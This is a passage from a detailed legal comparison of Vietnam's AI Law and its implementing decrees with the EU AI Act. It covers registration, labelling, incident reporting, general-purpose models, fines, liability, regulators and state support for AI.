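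A foreign company that sold the loan program in Vietnam under its own name would need only a contact point there, because Decision 33 applies the stricter local-presence rule only to the six systems above, most of which only public authorities would buy. The October draft would have required a local entity or agent for every foreign high-risk system, and a representative or contact point for medium-risk ones.

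### Notification and registration

After the assessment, the bank publishes the results on Vietnam's national AI portal. It must also use the portal to notify the ministry of the program's risk level before putting the program into use. The portal automatically issues an identification code and a confirmation, so the bank does not have to wait for an official's decision. VCI Legal says companies may also send the information directly from their own software.

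According to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), the portal opened on 28 August 2026, almost two months after the filing deadline for older systems. The portal also accepts incident reports and publishes information on how the authorities have dealt with violations.

In the EU, the bank would sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the program in a public EU database, again without needing prior approval. A provider that claims the exemption for harmless Annex III systems must also register them.

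Vietnam requires more paperwork than the EU for medium-risk systems. The provider of a customer-service chatbot may have to prepare a dossier and notify the ministry. In the EU, the same provider must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, but it does not have to register the chatbot. MediaLaws describes Vietnam's procedure as one of minimal administrative delay, and the automatic code supports that description. Still, each system needs its own notice, so a small company with ten chatbots would have to file ten.

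### Labels

Little of the loan program's output needs a label, because it produces a decision and no images or recordings. But if the bank lets applicants talk to a chatbot, both laws require the provider to design it so that applicants know it is AI. The AI Act makes an exception where it would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person that the chatbot is AI. Vietnam's October draft had that exception too, but the final text allows only exceptions provided by law.

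Both laws require providers to add a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or digital signature, to synthetic audio, images and video. The EU requires this for text as well. Both laws also require deployers to visibly label deepfakes, meaning content that imitates real people or events, with lighter rules for films and art.

The EU and Vietnam have different disclosure rules for AI-generated articles. In the EU, a deployer must disclose AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. In Vietnam, disclosure depends on whether the content could confuse people about the authenticity of events or persons, and there is no general exception for edited text. According to Viet An Law, Decree 142 has four exemptions from visible labels: technical editing, help with correcting, summarising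 or translating text without distorting it, internal use, and research in a controlled setting. A newspaper that has AI write a news report and an editor check it would normally need no label in the EU, but it might still need a notice in Vietnam.

VCI Legal says that Vietnam's labelling duty applied from 1 May 2026 with no grace period. That is clear for new systems, but Article 35 of the law postpones compliance until 2027 for systems in use before March 2026. The article makes no exception for labels, and a decree cannot override a law. In the EU, the labelling rules have applied since 2 August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus gave providers of existing generators until 2 December to add the hidden marks.

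### Serious incidents after release

Suppose a fault makes the loan program refuse every applicant from one ethnic minority for a week. In Vietnam, this would probably be a serious infringement of people's rights, which Decree 142 lists as a serious incident alongside deaths, major property damage and disruption of public services. The provider must send a preliminary report within 72 hours if the incident is an emergency or the system is out of control, and within five working days otherwise. It must then report on the repairs within 15 days.

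Lawyers and journalists describe these deadlines differently. MLex reported 72 hours for serious incidents and five working days for others, while VCI Legal mentions only the 72 hours. Tilleke & Gibbins and Viet An Law both say the two deadlines apply to different kinds of serious incident, and Viet An Law's account follows Article 19 of the decree most closely. A company that is unsure can report within 72 hours.

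The reporting period starts when the company confirms the incident. To prevent delay, the decree requires the company to confirm it as soon as there is enough initial information, without waiting for a full investigation. Reporting is not an admission of fault. If nobody can reach the provider, the deployer must report the incident.

Article 73 of the AI Act generally allows more time. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The 15-day limit would apply to the faulty loan program.

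Vietnam's reporting duty also covers systems at every risk level, while Article 73 covers only high-risk ones. A medium-risk chatbot that gives a customer dangerous medical advice could trigger a report in Vietnam but not under Article 73. The AI Law's definition of an incident includes events that pose a risk of significant harm, although the decree, as Viet An Law summarises it, lists harm that has already happened.

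### General-purpose models

The duties described above apply to finished AI systems. Chapter V of the AI Act also regulates the general-purpose models they are built on, such as the large language models behind most chatbots. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk".

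The Act presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.2 × 10^25 and exceed it. The provider must then notify the Commission, but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold that have comparable capabilities.

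Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

Vietnam's AI Law has nothing comparable. In VGP's translation, it treats general-purpose models as something the country should build. Article 16 lists them among the infrastructure the state will invest in, alongside language models for Vietnamese and minority languages, and Article 18 makes them a research priority. Decree 142 exempts models from risk classification unless, according to its Article 6 as quoted by Nam Dương, a model is a component of a particular system.

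Articles 20 to 22 of the 10 October draft would have required providers of general-purpose models to assess risks, publish basic information about capabilities and limits, keep technical files and help companies that build on their models to comply. The draft also had a category for systemic risk, with a computing threshold that the Government would set later. Providers in that category would have had to run adversarial tests and notify the authorities before release, and the authorities could have banned a non-compliant model from the Vietnamese market. Most of this follows the AI Act closely, though the draft's articles on models left out the copyright policy and the summary of training content that the Act requires.

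It is unclear why these articles disappeared. One plausible reason is that most of the burden would have fallen on American and Chinese developers, whose models many Vietnamese companies use. A developer that found the duties too costly could have withdrawn its model, since Vietnam is a much smaller market than the EU. The change also fits a law that treats models as national infrastructure.

A Vietnamese company that builds on a foreign model still has duties. Suppose a travel agency in Da Nang connects a booking assistant to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and offers it under the agency's name. The agency is the provider of an AI system, so it must classify the assistant (probably as medium-risk), write the dossier, notify the ministry and make sure customers know they are talking to AI. It must also report serious incidents and explain the assistant's purpose and working principles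 if inspectors ask. If it later connects the assistant to a new model or adds functions that raise the risk, it must review the classification.

The agency cannot see inside the model, but Decree 142 requires only information within the agency's lawful access and control. The AI Law gives it no right to more from the model's developer, whereas EU law would. The agency may still benefit from the European rules, because a developer that has prepared documentation for customers in Europe can give the same documents to customers in Da Nang.

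Under Vietnam's law, a foreign developer that offers its own chatbot to people in Vietnam is the provider of that system and has to classify it and notify the ministry. If the developer only supplies the model to the travel agency, it does not have to file anything before release. After a serious incident, the authorities could still hold it to a developer's duties, but those might be hard to enforce against a company with no office or contact point in the country.

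## Fines, the state's role and analysts' assessments

The EU AI Act sets a maximum fine for a bank that releases its loan program without these steps. Nine months after Vietnam's AI Law took effect, the Government appears not to have set any fines for breaching the law's own duties.

### Fines

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three ceilings. Each is a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or a fixed sum, whichever is higher:

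- 7% or €35 million for a banned practice
- 3% or €15 million for breaching most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and labels
- 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities or assessment bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. National authorities impose most of these fines. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has itself been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million.

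Vietnam's drafters considered fines on a similar scale. A 2025 draft would have allowed fines of up to 2% of revenue, and VietNamNet reported fines of up to VND 2 billion (about €67,000 at roughly 30,000 dong to the euro). The Assembly passed the law without either figure. Article 29 provides only that sanctions depend on the nature, severity and consequences of the violation, and leaves the details to the Government.

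Officials in Vietnam may fine only violations that a legal instrument defines. The Government normally defines violations and sets the fines in a separate sanctions decree for each field. According to VOV, the official plan for implementing the AI Law provided for two decrees in 2026, one with detailed rules and one on the development fund. Neither was meant to cover sanctions. However, the Government issued several sanctions decrees for neighbouring fields between August and November.

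| Decree (2026) | Field | Highest fine for an organisation | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | Cybersecurity | VND 200 million | Fake content online |
| 330 | Personal data | VND 3 billion, or more for selling data or sending it abroad | Personal data used to train or run a system |
| 401 | Digital technology industry | VND 200 million | False applications for AI data-centre incentives |
| 415 | Science and technology | VND 100 million | Breaches during sandbox trials |

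Decree 401, which takes effect on 22 December 2026, sets fines under the digital technology law, whose AI chapter the AI Law repealed. The Government's online newspaper describes the decree in *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, 2026), and Thái Hà (2026) lists the offences more fully in *Tất cả người dân trên cả nước chú ý quy định*. The only offence in either account that mentions AI is lying in an application for state incentives for a large AI data centre, which carries a fine of VND 150 million to 200 million. Neither account lists a fine for failing to classify a system, notify the ministry, assess conformity or label content.

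Two general clauses of Decree 401 could still apply to AI. One punishes the use of digital technology products or services for prohibited acts, if no more specific rule applies. The other punishes anyone who misuses the industry's activities to harm national security, public order or other people's rights. Officials might use these clauses against a company that ran a scam chatbot, but probably not against a bank that merely skipped the assessment of its loan program.

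The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) is more relevant to deepfakes. The Ministry of Public Security proposed it, and Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reported in May that the draft targeted false content made with AI. The maximum fine for an organisation is VND 200 million if officials classify the deepfake as a cybersecurity violation and VND 3 billion if they classify it as a misuse of personal data.

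A company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion that breached the duties for high-risk systems could be fined up to €30 million in the EU, where the maximum is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover. Vietnam's abandoned 2% rule would have allowed a fine of up to €20 million if it had applied to the same turnover. At present, the company appears to face no fine in Vietnam. If a future decree copied the VND 200 million ceiling, the maximum would be about €6,700, or roughly 1/4,500 of the EU figure.

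The gap is much narrower for small companies. A firm with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000 in the EU, about nine times VND 200 million. Nobody in the EU can yet be fined for breaching the high-risk duties, which begin only in December 2027.

The €1 billion company could face a much larger fine in Vietnam under data law. Decree 330 allows a fine of up to 5% of the previous year's revenue for unlawfully transferring personal data across borders. That would be €50 million if officials count worldwide revenue, but the decree does not specify whether they should. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation caps fines for unlawful transfers at 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. A foreign provider whose loan program sends Vietnamese applicants' files to servers abroad should therefore worry about data law before the AI Law. Vietnam's revenue-based fine for data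 transfers also suggests that the Assembly could have kept one for AI if it had wanted to.

### Suspension, recall and compensation

Without fines, the Vietnamese authorities depend mainly on orders. They can suspend a system if an inspection finds that the provider classified it wrongly or dishonestly. After a serious incident, they can require the company to suspend, recall or reassess the system. A month's suspension of a loan system would probably cost a large bank far more than VND 200 million. The authorities must also publish their inspection findings and sanctions, and serious violations can lead to criminal prosecution.

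European authorities have similar powers. They can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and the Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model. The AI Act sets out a more detailed procedure, with an evaluation, a period for the provider to correct the fault and notice to other member states, whereas Article 12 of Vietnam's law lets the authorities act "when necessary".

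Vietnam's law goes further than the AI Act on compensation. Under Article 29, if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone managed and used it correctly, the deployer must still compensate the victim. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the provider, the developer or others involved, subject to their contracts. The deployer is not liable if the victim caused all the damage intentionally or, unless another law provides otherwise, in cases of force majeure or emergency. If a hacker caused the damage, the hacker is liable, but a deployer or provider whose fault let the hacker in shares that liability. The law encourages companies to insure themselves.

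The AI Act has no rule on compensation. The EU's main rules on the subject are in the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes the manufacturer liable without fault if a defective product kills or injures someone, damages property or destroys data. The victim must show that the product was defective, although a court may presume this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on fault-based claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Other claims depend largely on national law.

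If a robot on Vietnam's high-risk list injures a patient in Hanoi, the patient can claim from the hospital without showing that anyone made a mistake. In Lyon, the patient could claim from the manufacturer by showing that the robot was defective, or from the hospital under French law. The Vietnamese route is simpler for the victim, who knows the hospital but may know nothing about the supplier. But it puts more risk on the hospital, especially if its contract with a foreign supplier limits what it can recover.

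This protection depends on the list of high-risk systems. A Vietnamese hospital that uses a program to detect cancer in chest scans does not have this liability, because the program is not on the list. A bank can also avoid it by having a credit officer independently approve every loan, since its program would then no longer be high-risk. In both cases, victims must rely on ordinary civil law.

### Who regulates

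Vietnamese law calls the government's work on AI "state management", a term that covers planning and promotion as well as supervision. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads this work. It receives notifications, advises on classification, runs the AI portal and issues the national ethics framework. Other ministries regulate AI in their own sectors, and provincial governments supervise it in their territory. The Prime Minister decides which systems are high-risk, which of them need outside certification and which applications must run on national infrastructure.

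The Ministry of Public Security helps implement the AI Law, although the statute never names it. Under the implementation plan, the ministry is responsible for data security and the infrastructure of the National Data Centre. The centre will house the national AI database, according to Thuy Dung's *Viet Nam to establish national AI development fund for 2026-2027 period* (2026). The ministry also approves one class of regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which some rules may be relaxed. Decree 142 sorts these trials into levels, and Level 3 applications go to the ministry, according to VCI Legal.

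The EU divides enforcement between the Commission and the member states. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities for AI systems and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside assessors known as notified bodies. Financial supervisors normally check the AI that banks use in their financial services. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority.

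The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias. Vietnam's law requires the organisations that assess and audit AI systems to be independent, but not the regulator. The ministry responsible for building up Vietnam's AI industry also decides whether to suspend a Vietnamese company's product. The EU has a milder version of this conflict, since the Commission both finances European AI and supervises the makers of general-purpose models.

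Both systems offer some relief to companies that test products in a sandbox. In Vietnam, the authorities may use the results of a sandbox trial to recognise a conformity assessment or to exempt the company from some duties. VCI Legal stresses that relief during the trial covers only the approved test and is not a licence to sell the product. In the EU, a participant receives a report that can speed up its conformity assessment, but it must still meet the Act's requirements before release. If it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for infringing the Act, though it remains liable for harm to others.

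Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026) reports that Decree 415 of 19 November allows fines of up to VND 100 million for sandbox breaches with serious consequences. The decree enforces the law on science and technology, which also governs AI sandboxes under Article 21 of the AI Law. As a result, a company that breaks the rules of an AI sandbox may face a clearer fine than one that releases an unassessed high-risk system without entering a sandbox.

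### What the state builds and pays for

Much of Vietnam's law concerns matters that the AI Act barely touches. Article 22 provides for a national AI development fund that is separate from the state budget but can receive money from it, as well as from domestic and foreign donors. The fund can support infrastructure, research, companies and training. It can finance projects that may fail and can spend money without waiting for the next fiscal year. The implementation plan schedules the fund's creation for 2026–2027.

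Small companies and start-ups are entitled to free model dossiers and tools for checking their own systems, and to help with the cost of conformity assessments. Those with a feasible project can also receive vouchers for computing power, shared data, language models and technical advice. Dân trí's *Doanh nghiệp vừa và nhỏ có cơ hội được hỗ trợ* (2026) describes a state pilot that provides up to VND 3 billion for experts to help a small or medium-sized firm use AI. The maximum is 15 times the highest fine under Decree 401.

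The state will also build its own AI models and, under Article 16, invest in computing centres and testing platforms. Companies that sell AI products can receive tax incentives and priority in public purchasing.

One of these provisions requires important applications in essential sectors, on a list that the Prime Minister is to issue, to run on "national artificial intelligence infrastructure". A hospital or bank with a listed application might have to move it away from a foreign cloud service, depending on what counts as national infrastructure. Article 16 includes facilities that companies have built, so the servers need not be state-owned, but the rule could still exclude any provider that has no approved facilities in the country. The EU AI Act has no such requirement.

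The EU promotes AI as Vietnam does, but mostly through programmes separate from the AI Act. Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme pay for research and adoption. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its member states, supports "AI factories" where start-ups can train models. In 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The AI Act itself gives small companies priority access to sandboxes and requires notified bodies to take their size into account when setting fees.

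Vietnam put AI regulation and state support for AI companies in one statute, and the same ministry administers both. A start-up that relies on the state for vouchers and computing power may therefore hesitate to challenge a suspension order. But it may also find compliance easier, because the office that requires the dossier also provides the template.

### How analysts read the law

Much of the commentary predates the rules that now matter most. Baker McKenzie wrote about a draft of the law in autumn 2025, and Rajah & Tann Asia wrote about the statute in January 2026. The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* appeared after the law took effect in March but before Decree 142. VCI Legal, Tilleke & Gibbins and the law firm GvW (2026) wrote after the decree but before Decision 33.

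The most common reading is that Vietnam followed the EU. Baker McKenzie's article, first published by the privacy association IAPP, emphasises the draft's "EU inspirations". Le and Do go further, describing a "Brussels effect". Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined that term, distinguishes between companies that apply EU rules worldwide and governments that copy EU laws. Vietnam can only be an example of the second kind, and only a partial one, because the Assembly cut material from the drafts, including the revenue-based fines and the duties for general-purpose models. These are among the parts of the AI Act that worry large technology companies most.

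Interpreting Vietnamese law using the EU Act's concepts can also cause mistakes. For example, GvW lists importers among those with duties under Decree 142, although the AI Law defines no such role. A company's lawyers should check that a duty exists in the Vietnamese legislation before they design a compliance programme for it.

Vy Ngo Nguyen Thao argues that the law adopts the form of the EU's but gives officials broad discretion. There is good evidence for this in the statute, which leaves the meaning of high risk, the content of many duties and the size of fines to the executive, and lets officials suspend systems in loosely defined circumstances. Decree 142 and Decision 33 have since removed some of that discretion. A provider can now look for its product on a list, and the portal issues a code without an official's approval. The executive can still rewrite these rules quickly, but officials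 have less discretion over individual files. Sanctions are the exception, because until there is a scale of fines, a company cannot predict whether a missing dossier will lead to a reminder or a suspension.

Lawyers who advise companies tend to worry more about gaps than about discretion. The Shiv described the law as a framework whose practical effect would be limited until further rules arrived. That was right in March, but it now applies mainly to fines and technical guidance. VCI Legal presents Decree 142 as both "a strict legal framework for risk management" and a driver of innovation. The second claim is easier to defend, because the rules are strict about paperwork and incident reports but leave many sensitive uses, such as hiring software, outside the high-risk tier.

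The main human-rights objection is that Article 7's bans on dangerous fake content and on unlawful uses of AI can both apply to political speech. The ban on unlawful uses covers violations of Article 117 of the Penal Code, which punishes making or spreading material against the state and which human-rights organisations have long criticised. The AI Law did not create that offence, so abolishing Article 7 would not protect a dissident who publishes an AI-generated video. However, Article 7 extends the prohibition to people who knowingly build or supply the tool for that purpose. The EU AI Act has no equivalent, and national courts in the EU must apply any speech offences in line with the European Convention on Human Rights.

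Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security defended its stricter rules on deepfakes by citing growing abuse online, Việt Nam News reported. The law also addresses some of the critics' concerns. Article 4 guarantees human rights and privacy, and Article 31 requires officials to keep their demands for information necessary and proportionate. But Article 4 lists national security alongside those rights without ranking them, and the law gives no independent regulator the job of resolving conflicts between them.
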